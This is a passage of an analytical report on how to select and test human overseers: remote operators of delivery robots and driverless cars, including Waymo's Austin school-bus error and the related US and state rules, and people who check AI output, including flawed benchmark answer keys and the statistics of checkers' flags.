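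The calculation's least realistic assumption is that robots get into trouble independently. Rain, a street festival or a failing mobile network can affect all of them at once. Suppose each robot needs help 1% of the time on nine days out of ten and 11% of the time on the tenth, when it rains heavily. The average is still 2%, but on the rainy day two or more robots need help at once 66% of the time. In an interview with 전 (2026), *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, the head of Woowa's robotics lab said that the team was still improving how the robots drive in bad weather. He also expects robots to take over deliveries in weather that is hard for human riders. So demand for the robots may be highest on the days when their operators are busiest, and a company that staffs for the average will be short of operators on those days.

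Escalation has to work differently for robots than for labelling, because a robot halfway across a road can't wait in a queue for an expert. The robot needs something safe to do until help arrives, such as finishing the crossing if the way is clear, and the software should put robots in the road ahead of robots on the pavement. The more skilled person whom an operator calls for help also has to be free at that moment, so the client has to pay someone experienced to have spare time, rather than keeping its experts busy all day as it would in a labelling project.

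Operators therefore need to practise with more than one robot at a time. In a simple exercise, the candidate is helping one robot past some bins when another stops in a crossing. She should leave the first somewhere safe, deal with the second and then remember to go back. The client can repeat this with three requests, one of which she ought to escalate, and see whether she does so immediately or only after trying everything herself. It should also run the exercise after the candidate has had nothing to do for half an hour, because operators will spend most of a good day waiting.

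Lee and Rojas report how much less often people have to step in, but not how the companies choose or train them. That information would be at least as useful to a city deciding whether to allow the robots. A figure such as 20 robots per operator is reassuring only if operators have shown that they can cope when two robots require help at once.

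## Remote assistants for driverless vehicles

Companies that run driverless cars and trucks have disclosed much more about their remote staff than delivery companies have, mainly because a US senator asked them to. In February 2026, Edward Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, which runs trucks, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which work mostly on passenger vehicles. Their letters describe how they choose, train and check the people who help their vehicles in traffic. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office based on the letters, adds some answers his staff obtained later. Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves.

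### Choosing and training assistants

Six of the seven letters mention a check of the applicant's driving record. Aurora's requirements are fairly typical. Applicants need a US driving licence, at least five years of driving history and a clean record, and must pass a drug and alcohol test (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Motional's letter mentions only a background check, but the company later told Markey's staff that its assistants have US licences, except for a few who can't get one because of a physical disability.

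Like a crowdworker's approval rate, a driving record doesn't measure how well someone can do the job. Someone who can't operate a brake pedal may read an unfamiliar junction on a screen better than someone who has driven safely for five years. Waymo also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition. These tests are closer to the job, since an assistant may have to say whether a light is red or amber.

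| Company | Licence and driving record | Drug and alcohol tests | Training and assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US licence, five years' driving, clean record | Before hiring and on suspicion | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments |
| May Mobility | US licence, record check | None mentioned, but a question about sobriety before each shift | Short course, scored knowledge and simulator tests, supervised live work |
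| Motional | US licence, with exceptions for disability | If someone seems impaired | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work |
| Nuro | US licence, clean record | Regular | A "structured" programme, without details |
| Tesla | US licence for at least three years, clean record | Before hiring, at random, on suspicion and after accidents | Classroom and in-car training, simulated cases, two evaluations |
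| Waymo | Local licence, five years' clean record | Before hiring, at random and on suspicion | Lectures, shadowing, simulation, supervised live work, a test for each type of request |
| Zoox | Driving licence, record check | Before hiring | Training that follows California's rules, without details |

May Mobility describes the clearest progression from training to supervised work. Trainees take a course lasting several days and practise in a simulator. Assessors then score their knowledge and simulator work against fixed criteria. Those who pass help real vehicles under close supervision, first on private roads and then on public ones.

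The companies also look for different kinds of experience. May Mobility requires previous work in remote operations and strongly prefers a relevant degree, Tesla prefers people who have worked in ride-hailing, and Aurora has retrained some of its own commercially licensed drivers. None offers evidence that people with its preferred background make better assistants.

The letters also leave out pass marks and the number of trainees who fail, so an outsider can't tell how demanding the tests are. Waymo had an outside organisation, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one site and confirmed that Waymo followed an industry guide to remote assistance. The audit is decent evidence that the training takes place, but it doesn't show how often trained people make mistakes.

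### Shifts, checks and unanswered questions

| Company | Shift | How it measures performance | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Unspecified measures of efficiency and performance | Investigation, possible changes to tools or procedures |
| May Mobility | About 8 hours, with 80 minutes of breaks | Records of past sessions, live observation | Simulation of the event, coaching, dismissal if problems persist |
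| Motional | Not stated | Requests completed, time to connect and resolve them | Not stated |
| Nuro | Not stated | Unspecified monitoring | Not stated |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work, plus breaks | Random audits of whether the action was correct | Removal from live work for coaching |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours | Correctness and handling time | Immediate loss of certification, retraining |
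| Zoox | Not stated | Tests, audits, live supervision | Immediate feedback |

Motional and Waymo both measure how quickly remote assistants answer, which could encourage people to answer before they have looked properly. Software can easily record a slow answer, but a wrong one may go unnoticed unless someone reviews it. A company could reduce this pressure by setting a generous time limit and ignoring speed within it.

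Aurora's assistants work long, 12-hour shifts, but only three or four days in a row. They leave their desks during breaks and can report fatigue without punishment. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. The letters don't include the error rates by hour of shift that would show whether either schedule works.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants help their vehicles. That figure is one of the most useful for judging a qualification test, because the tolerable error rate depends on the number of requests. If assistants make one serious mistake in 10,000 answers, a fleet that sends 10,000 requests a year has about one a year, while a fleet that sends a million has about 100.

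The companies also gave little detail about past accidents. Motional said remote help had never contributed to a crash or near miss. May Mobility and Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality, Tesla skipped the question, and Zoox referred to its public crash reports. Nuro reported no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million autonomous miles but didn't discuss near misses. Aurora said its assistants only give advice and the truck acts on it only when it is safe, which assumes that bad advice can't cause an accident.

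### Advice, nudges and direct control

Most of the companies allow only remote assistance. At Motional, for example, a car that meets unusual traffic controls stops and proposes a plan. The assistant can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area, and the car then checks whether the manoeuvre is safe. The work changes as the software improves. Fixed obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by March 2026, so a test based on the 2022 requests would mostly cover situations that are now uncommon.

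Tesla also allows teleoperation as a last resort. Its assistants can nudge a car forwards or backwards and, if nothing else works, briefly take direct control at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla requires the car to be stationary first and the connection to be good enough. Tesla didn't disclose its delay, but if it were 300 milliseconds, a car at 10 miles per hour would travel 1.3 metres before the assistant saw what its camera filmed. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, writes that one of Tesla's crash reports to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, falls into the category of a remote operator collision. Tesla's assistants therefore need a steering test as well as a test of judgement.

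Waymo doesn't use remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained person can tell the car to move forward at 2 miles per hour with the wheels at a fixed angle. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training, so Waymo's only evidence that its staff could use it safely came from that training.

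### Who answers Waymo's requests

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines, where they work through contractors under the company's supervision, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan.

Waymo's remote assistants respond to individual requests rather than each watching a group of cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request and continues to make its own decisions. Software routes the request to an available assistant certified for that type, who might check whether a passenger has left a mess or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car usually resolves the question before anyone answers. Otherwise, it receives the advice within seconds and decides whether to follow it, and the assistant becomes available for another request.

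The Event Response Team, made up of Waymo's most senior assistants, works only in the United States. It handles collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. Software also prevents people from using tools they aren't certified to use, so an assistant in the Philippines can't take on one of these cases by accident.

Waymo mostly assigns harder work by the type of request. Its letter doesn't describe a procedure for an ordinary assistant to pass a confusing request to the response team, though supervisors can help and staff must escalate if the connection becomes too slow. Assigning work by type works for a collision, which is obviously serious. But a car may classify a request as routine because it has misinterpreted the scene, and the assistant who receives it needs an easy way to say that she isn't sure.

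The staffing figures also give a rough limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars made more than 400,000 trips a week. Even if every assistant was always busy, that allows at most about 1 minute and 46 seconds per trip. This is too little time to supervise every trip from start to finish, but enough to answer several 15-second requests on each one.

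### The dispute over overseas assistants

Markey's office objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines because a longer connection may delay advice or fail more often, and because foreign laws may apply to the data instead of US ones. The staff also hold Philippine driving licences, and the office argues that anyone who influences a car on an American road should have passed an American driving test.

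Waymo replies that its assistants never drive, that it trains them in local road rules and that the car stays in control. Overseas staff must also speak English at an upper-intermediate level. The response team handles the hardest cases. For security, Waymo encrypts the connection, controls access to its offices and requires staff to use company devices. If one centre fails, another can take over.

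The evidence on delay favours Waymo more than its critics. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from those abroad. The extra 200 milliseconds per round trip would matter a great deal to someone steering remotely, but it adds only 4% to a five-second exchange. Motional later told Markey's staff that information took 300 milliseconds to travel from its cars to its assistants in Las Vegas. May Mobility, whose staff are in Michigan, gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds. These figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but they suggest that an assistant's location is not a reliable substitute for measuring the delay.

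The argument about licences is stronger, because advice can depend on local rules. Someone may see a school bus clearly and not know that oncoming traffic must stop for it. But a US licence is weak evidence that an assistant knows the local rules, since many people passed their test decades ago and rules differ between states. A test on the rules of each city where an assistant's cars operate would check this more directly. Waymo could resolve much of the dispute by publishing the results of such a test for its American and Philippine staff, along with their error rates on the same types of request.

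### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented error by a remote assistant happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives the federal crash investigators' preliminary account. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

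Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Nobody crashed, and the investigators haven't yet determined the cause.

The Markey report considers whether this assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection caused the mistake. The assistant was working in Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff would not have prevented it. A delay of a fraction of a second probably doesn't explain it either, because the car had already stood there while three others passed. The assistant may have had a poor view, looked too quickly or misunderstood the question.

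All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This safeguard works best when the vehicle can detect the danger itself. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. In Austin, the assistant gave a wrong answer to a factual question rather than suggesting a dangerous path, and the car had sent the question because it needed help with that fact.

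For example, suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that the bus's signals are active, or odds of 9 to 1. It also assumes that assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no. A "No" then divides the odds by 99, to 1 to 11, which is about an 8% chance that the signals are active. A higher assumed accuracy would make the software even less able to protect people from an assistant's mistake.

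Even an 8% chance of illegally passing a bus while children are boarding should keep the car stopped, because waiting takes perhaps a minute and driving on could kill someone. For questions like this, the car could require a second person to confirm any answer that lets it proceed. If each person was wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. But they might make the same mistake if they saw the same unclear picture, so the second person should get a different camera view or a few more seconds of video.

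Assistants can't be blamed for all of these violations. In an earlier incident, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, past children getting off. NHTSA didn't mention any remote advice in its description of the incident. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings by the time Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

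The recall was a software update that Waymo finished installing in the November before the January error. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after it. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) notes that Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice and report the car.

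### What 300 perfect answers prove

A test can easily miss an assistant who makes this kind of mistake once in a few hundred requests. Someone who is wrong 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of answering 300 independent questions perfectly. A perfect score on 300 questions therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the assistant's error rate is below about 1%.

If a worker answers every question correctly, the upper limit on her error rate is roughly three divided by the number of questions. Showing that her error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct answers with no mistakes, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. At 30 seconds per question, these tests would last 25 and 250 hours. She would also get tired, so a mistake in the last hour might be due more to the test's length than to how she normally works.

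The limit applies only to questions like those in the test. If six of the 300 scenes show a school bus, her error rate on school buses could be as high as 39% even if she gets all six right. Someone who gets one in 20 school bus scenes wrong would still have a 74% chance of getting all six right. With 60 school bus scenes, the chance of a perfect score falls below 5%, and the test takes only half an hour. Each dangerous situation therefore needs its own set of questions.

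Simulators make this testing affordable. Waymo trains people with recordings of real events, and May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into new simulations. Both methods could supply gold questions, since the company can often tell the right answer from what happened next. The test should also include school buses with their signals off, partly hidden stop arms and other vehicles passing illegally.

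A replay tests only the person, so to test the whole system a company can stage events on a closed road, with a real bus, a real car and an assistant who doesn't know what is coming. These tests can reveal that the camera image is too dark or that the question put to the assistant is confusing. Staging is too slow for hundreds of trials, but a few dozen scenes would show whether the recordings used in replays resemble live work.

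People also behave differently when they know they are taking a test. A company could add recorded scenes to the live queue as hidden checks, as long as the answers never reach a vehicle and real requests always come first. None of the seven letters describes this. Waymo and Tesla instead review samples of past work, but a random review of 1% of requests would miss about 99% of mistakes. Reviewing every answer about a school bus would be far more useful, and the car's later video would often show whether the answer was right.

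Pooling results can also give an estimate of the assistants' average error rate, which no individual test can provide. If 200 assistants each judge 150 school bus scenes without a mistake, those 30,000 answers suggest that the average is below 0.01%. This is weak evidence about any one assistant, but it would help a regulator decide whether the arrangement is safe.

### What the law requires

Legislators, most clearly in California, have concentrated on where remote assistants work and which licence they hold. An early version of California's Senate Bill 1246 would have required remote assistants and remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a California licence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the two jobs are very different. It also criticised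 a requirement for at least one remote worker per three vehicles because it did not account for how often the vehicles needed help. Across Waymo's fleet, that ratio would have meant 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

The governor signed a narrower version on 30 September 2026. From July 2028, remote drivers must be in the United States and have a US licence, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by San Francisco's transport authority. The summary lists no such rule for people who only give advice, so Waymo can presumably keep using its Philippine staff for that. California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, defined a remote driver as someone who takes over at least part of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. Tesla's direct control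 seems to meet that definition.

California already regulates some of the work. In its letter, Zoox cites the state's training requirements for remote staff, and Nuro reports that the state's motor vehicle department reviews its California-based assistants before adding them to the company's permits. But the bill's author says remote staff don't currently need a California licence.

A federal bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, is stricter but covers only commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, but the full House had not yet voted when Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) wrote *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* in June. They explain that remote drivers would need the same qualifications as ordinary commercial drivers, and that time spent monitoring a vehicle would count as driving time. If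 the limits on driving time covered Aurora's assistants, the company might have to shorten their 12-hour shifts. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes a clause that would also require all remote assistants for these vehicles to be in the United States.

A bill in Washington, DC, revised in November 2026, would let the city's regulator limit remote operators' hours, set the number of vehicles per operator and require a driving licence (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Leaving these details to a regulator seems sensible, because the right number of vehicles per operator will change with the software.

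Germany's 2022 ordinance on autonomous driving, as adopted, required the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle to have a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a technician's qualification. Technical knowledge should help a supervisor diagnose a fault, but there is no obvious reason it would help them notice a school bus's stop arm. A law could instead require companies to test assistants on specified dangerous scenes and report the results, including how many trainees fail.

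### Crowd methods that need an employer

Much of Waymo's system resembles crowdwork. Workers pass a separate test for each type of task, take short tasks from a shared pool and lose access after mistakes. Reviewers check a sample of their work, and the most experienced workers get the hardest cases. A platform could organise all of this with software and some reviewers, without employment contracts.

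Other safeguards depend on a workplace and regular shifts. Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floor and randomly tests 45% of its assistants for drugs and alcohol every three months. If each quarter's selection is independent, an assistant has about a 91% chance of being tested at least once a year. May Mobility's managers assess each person before every shift and can send someone home. A platform can ask a worker at home whether she is sober and rested, but it can't easily check her answer or find out whether she has just worked eight hours for another company.

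The same is true of training. A company can recover the cost of Motional's 60-day programme if people stay for a year, but a platform whose workers come and go would lose most of that money or expect them to train unpaid. Tesla takes people off live work for coaching. A freelancer might lose her income during that time, which would give her a good reason to hide a mistake that the company needs to know about.

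Waymo uses contractors in the Philippines, so direct employment isn't essential. It can still control the building, equipment and training there. It also encourages tired assistants to log out, after which the software stops sending them requests, but whether they do probably depends on whether the contractor keeps paying them. Waymo doesn't say in its letter whether they are still paid.

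## Testing people who verify AI output

Investigators could establish afterwards that the school bus in Austin had its lights flashing, so the remote assistant's "No" was clearly wrong. A client that hires people to check AI-written text or calculations often has no such evidence to check their answers against.

How a client should test people who verify AI output depends on what they will judge. If they will choose the more helpful of two replies, the client can decide which it prefers and look for people who agree. But when they will check whether a calculation is correct, the client's own answer may be wrong, and its test can then reject the best candidates.

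### Looking for people who agree with the developers

Meta described in unusual detail how it chose annotators for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023. The annotators wrote answers for the models to learn from and compared answers the models generated. Candidates had to pass four tests.

| Test | Content | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first part, then an average of 4 on the other two |
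| Guidelines | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, plus two answers to write | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80%, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| Judging quality | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on at least 27 |
| Writing | Answers to at least six of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

Only the language test depends little on Meta's preferences. The test of judging quality selects fairly sharply for people who think like Meta's team, because members of the team answered the questions first and candidates had to match their answers. Someone who agrees with the team 90% of the time has an 81% chance of passing, while someone who agrees 80% of the time has only a 23% chance.

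Another group of researchers used a much shorter test in 2023. They were developing instruction backtranslation, a cheap way to produce training examples by having a model write instructions that existing web text would answer. To find people who could compare answers, four of the researchers first judged pairs of answers to 200 questions from Reddit and Stack Exchange. The team then chose ten pairs on which all four preferred the same answer. Candidates on Mechanical Turk had to agree with the researchers on more than 85% of the ten, with "neither is better" counting as half, and explain their choices in writing. The team hired 29 of the 1,000 applicants.

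The team read the applicants' explanations and rejected people whose reasons made no sense. This mattered with so many applicants, because if all 1,000 had picked answers at random, about 11 would have matched the researchers on nine or more pairs.

Selecting for agreement is sensible if the client wants its product to have a consistent style. But the client may later mistake its annotators' agreement for evidence of what users want. Suppose the developers like short answers, and length is the only real difference in three of the ten test pairs. Applicants who like detail get at most seven right, so they all fail. The annotators then agree that short answers are better, even if the original applicants were evenly split. A client that wants to know what users like should test whether applicants read carefully and give sensible reasons, and then accept that their tastes differ.

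Asking people which answer they prefer can also miss a factual mistake. An example on the screening test's interface asked for the best moss for a rock garden in the American Midwest. One answer discussed winter cold and acidic soil and suggested visiting a nursery. The other began with the false statement that moss is not a plant, then asked for more detail. Neither named a species, so a gardener could reasonably prefer either. Someone checking facts would have to mark the statement about moss as wrong, whichever answer she preferred.

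### When the model knows more than the checker

Some questions are too hard to answer with a web search alone, as GPQA showed in 2023. It is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that people can't simply look up the answers. According to CodeSOTA, a website that tracks AI test results, specialists with a PhD score about 65% in their own field, while experts from other fields score 34%, even with web access. Random guessing among the four options would score 25% on average.

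Models have since outscored the specialists too. In April 2026, the seven best models on CodeSOTA's list scored between 89% and 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 of the questions. The human scores may come from a slightly different subset, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

A checker's score on questions like these is therefore a poor measure of how well she checks answers. If a model is right 92% of the time and a specialist 65%, replacing the model's answer with hers whenever they differ reduces accuracy to 65%. The client needs to know whether she can recognise the 8% of answers that are wrong and leave the rest unchanged.

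A platform can test a candidate by giving her the model's answers and counting how many errors she corrects and how many correct answers she makes wrong. If she changes ten answers in 100, fixing four and making six wrong, she has made the output worse, even if she has an impressive degree.

### Finding the right expert

Marketplaces for professionals, such as Mercor, use credentials and assessments to decide who can judge difficult material. A degree is too broad a credential for some of this material. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems across 11 themes from specialists in theoretical physics. They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, and a single expert might struggle to attempt every problem even within one theme. A client that hires "a physicist" to check a calculation about black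 holes may get someone who has never worked on anything similar.

Matching by subfield is better but requires a large pool of people. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had several dozen physicists, mostly at Yale, check problems from six collections, and assigned each problem to someone who knew its subfield. They still lacked the staff or expertise to check 14 of the 70 problems in one collection.

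An interview by a person or an AI system can show that someone knows a subfield's vocabulary, but not whether she would notice a wrong sign in a two-page derivation. A paid trial in which she checks finished answers can show that, but ten answers at 20 minutes each cost about $333 at $100 an hour. The trial can still be worth the money, since nearly half of the verified programmers from Prolific who took the privacy-caption test described earlier failed it.

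Even the right expert needs enough time to check an answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, and didn't expect their expert reviewers to verify a solution in full if this would take more than five minutes. By contrast, a typical problem in Chandra and colleagues' collection would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. At $100 an hour, five minutes cost about $8 and an eight-hour day costs $800. Few clients will pay $800 to check each of several thousand answers, so they have to choose which ones to check thoroughly.

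### Mistakes in the experts' answers

With such short reviews, many errors survived in Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. For biology, chemistry and health, the estimate was about 18%, or 25% if a single expert's dissent counted as disagreement. The figure therefore depends on how many experts review each answer and how their disagreements are resolved.

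FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab that builds AI agents for science, checked the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It found that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Ambiguous questions and missing assumptions also required revision, so these counts don't show that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Still, a client couldn't safely have tested a checker with a question picked at random from the original set.

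One reason for the high error rate is that Humanity's Last Exam filtered out questions that the models of the time could answer. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter removes 760 of them and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a model that solves one correctly appears to have failed. Errors then make up about 21% of the final set instead of 5%. A client that selects difficult gold questions by keeping those that models "fail" will have the same problem.

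Ansari and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam to study cases where a strong model disagrees with the answer key. Graders marked all the model's attempts wrong on 98 questions. The physicists then found that the question or the key was faulty in 86 of these cases. In four more, the model's answer was right but the grader had failed to recognise it, and the remaining eight were the model's mistakes.

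The physicists could see the model's answers, so a fluent derivation might have persuaded some of them too easily. The rise in the model's score from 47% to 79% after the audit isn't separate evidence that the physicists were right, because removing 86 questions that the model had always failed could have raised its score to about 82%.

A smaller test in the same study is more convincing on this point. The auditors examined all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter theory questions written by expert researchers, including those the model had answered correctly. They found faults in 30 and repaired 29 of them. Elsewhere, one question asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and their results differ by a factor of four.

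Software that marks answers can mark correct ones wrong. In one collection, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The answer key had √6P/18, which is equal, but the software gave no credit. Marking errors like this accounted for 40 of the 56 apparent failures in that collection. A client that uses similar software to mark checkers' corrections will fail people who write a right answer in a different form.

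Across all six collections, only 19 of 308 apparent errors were the model's.

### When the model was right and the specialists were wrong

The specialists who wrote problems for *TheoPhysEval* had an easier job than most people who write answer keys. Many took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some details, such as the number of dimensions, so that nobody could look up the result. They could then adapt their own code to find the new answer.

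GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3. The problem it missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution involves some wordplay on the question's terms.

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

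This happened to people at the top of their field, on problems they had chosen themselves, so a client can't expect fewer mistakes from an expert who writes 30 gold questions in an afternoon.

The team may also have missed some errors. It looked more closely when Astra disagreed with the key, but if both had the same wrong answer, Astra got the point and nobody had a reason to check. Some specialists had used AI tools while solving their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

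But running Astra on all 50 problems cost only $116, about as much as an hour of a professional's time, and it flagged the few solutions that the specialists needed to recheck.

### Gold questions for checkers

Answers that graders have marked wrong are a bad source of real model errors for a test, because many may not contain one. In the physics audit, only eight of the 98 "wrong" answers to Humanity's Last Exam contained a model error. If a client built a test from those 98 answers and expected candidates to find a model error in each, a perfect checker would score 8%.

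A safer method is to start with an answer that experts have verified and plant an error like those that strong models still make. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol kept getting wrong even after the corrections, and found that much of the work was often sound. In all four attempts at a question about the sum of three factors, the model correctly found the factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals. In another case, it copied a minus sign from a correct paper that calculated a slightly different quantity. Chandra and colleagues saw weaker models apply five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem.

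A checker who looks only for arithmetic slips and false citations would miss all three mistakes. To find them, she has to compare the final answer with the question and check whether each borrowed result applies. Planted errors can still be easier to spot than real ones, so the client should include some real errors in the test that experts have confirmed.

The client also needs to check its answer key before anyone takes the test, and writing out the full solutions helps. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where experts wrote questions for AI models. In several cases, writing down the solution exposed a mistake. Many contributors also revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing the models' replies.

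Another inexpensive way to check the answer key is to compare it with several models' answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. It found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, and none in the keys to two other exams. Most of the other questions reviewed were hard, or depended on an image or on another question.

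If the client corrects its answer key only where models disagree with it, the remaining errors are ones the models share. Careful checkers then lose marks for catching these errors, and anyone who secretly copies a model's verdicts is rewarded. To reduce this bias, an expert should also solve a random sample of the questions where the models agree with the key, without seeing the key or the models' answers.

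Experts also have to check any gold questions that software generates. In *VeRA* (2026), experts audited 2,299 machine-generated problems that were meant to be harder than the originals. About three-quarters passed at first, and another 454 passed after repairs.

A separate audit of 209 generated variants found no errors. That is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.4% if the variants are independent. But variants from the same family share the program that calculates their answers, so one bug could affect several. Counting each of the 149 families only once raises the limit to 2.0%. A test would be better with one variant from each of 30 families than with ten from each of three.

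The client should not score questions that remain in dispute, like the 689 that Zhai and colleagues couldn't settle. It should also ask candidates for a short reason whenever they reject an answer. If the key lists that answer as correct and the reason is specific, an expert can read the reason before marking the candidate down. Paying a bonus for confirmed errors in the key would cost little and encourage candidates to report them.

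### Why most flags are wrong

Even good gold questions can mislead if the test contains too many errors. In a batch of 10,000 AI answers with a 2% error rate, which was Astra's rate in *TheoPhysEval*, 200 answers are wrong. A checker who catches 80% of the errors flags 160 of them. If she also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 correct answers, she adds 490 false alarms. Only 160 of her 650 flags, about a quarter, are right.

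A test in which half the answers are wrong overstates how often a checker's flags will be right on work with fewer errors, even if her skill stays the same. Out of 100 test answers, a checker who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good answers would catch 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly flag two or three of the 50 good answers, so about 94% of her flags would be right.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Share of her flags that are right | Her overall accuracy | Accuracy of approving everything |
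|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 64% | 93.5% | 90% |
| 2% | 25% | 94.7% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 94.9% | 99.5% |

When 2% of answers are wrong, someone who approves every answer without reading it has a higher overall accuracy than this checker. A client that pays or promotes people for overall accuracy would therefore reward them for not reading the answers.

The checker is still useful if the client treats each flag as a request for expert review. An expert then has to check 650 answers instead of 10,000, and 40 errors remain among the 9,350 unflagged answers, a rate of 0.4%. Letting the checker rewrite flagged answers without review would be a mistake, because she could fix at most 160 and might spoil 490.

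Reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of a checker's flags more than catching extra errors does. If 2% of answers are wrong, a checker who catches every error but also flags 5% of good answers will be right about 29% of her flags. If she catches only 80% of errors but flags just 1% of good answers, she will be right about 62% of them.

The test therefore needs many good answers as well as enough bad ones. With 50 good answers, a checker who wrongly flags 5% makes 2.5 false alarms on average and one who wrongly flags 1% makes 0.5, so luck can easily reverse their order. With 200 good answers, the averages are 10 and 2, and luck is unlikely to reverse the order.

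Checking 200 answers at five minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, which is too long for an entry test. The client can admit workers with a shorter test and count their false alarms during supervised work, when most of the answers will be good. The client also needs to plant errors of each dangerous kind and count how many the workers catch, because real errors will be too rare to measure this.

### Checking with a model's help

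The audits of answer keys are also examples of people checking with AI assistance. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and compared the results with the official answer. Outside experts also judged the questions, and internal experts made the final decision. If a question needed repair, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections.

Eight models then scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had been faulty. The procedure itself produced some of this gain, because the models' answers had influenced which questions the experts examined and how they repaired them. Neither this audit nor *TheoPhysEval* compared experts who had AI help with similar experts who worked alone. The specialists in *TheoPhysEval* found mistakes they had missed before, but it is unknown how many they would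 have found by rechecking their work without AI help.

A client can extend the earlier calculation to estimate what a model adds. Suppose a second model reviews the same 10,000 answers, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the good answers. If its mistakes are independent of the checker's, the flags divide as follows.

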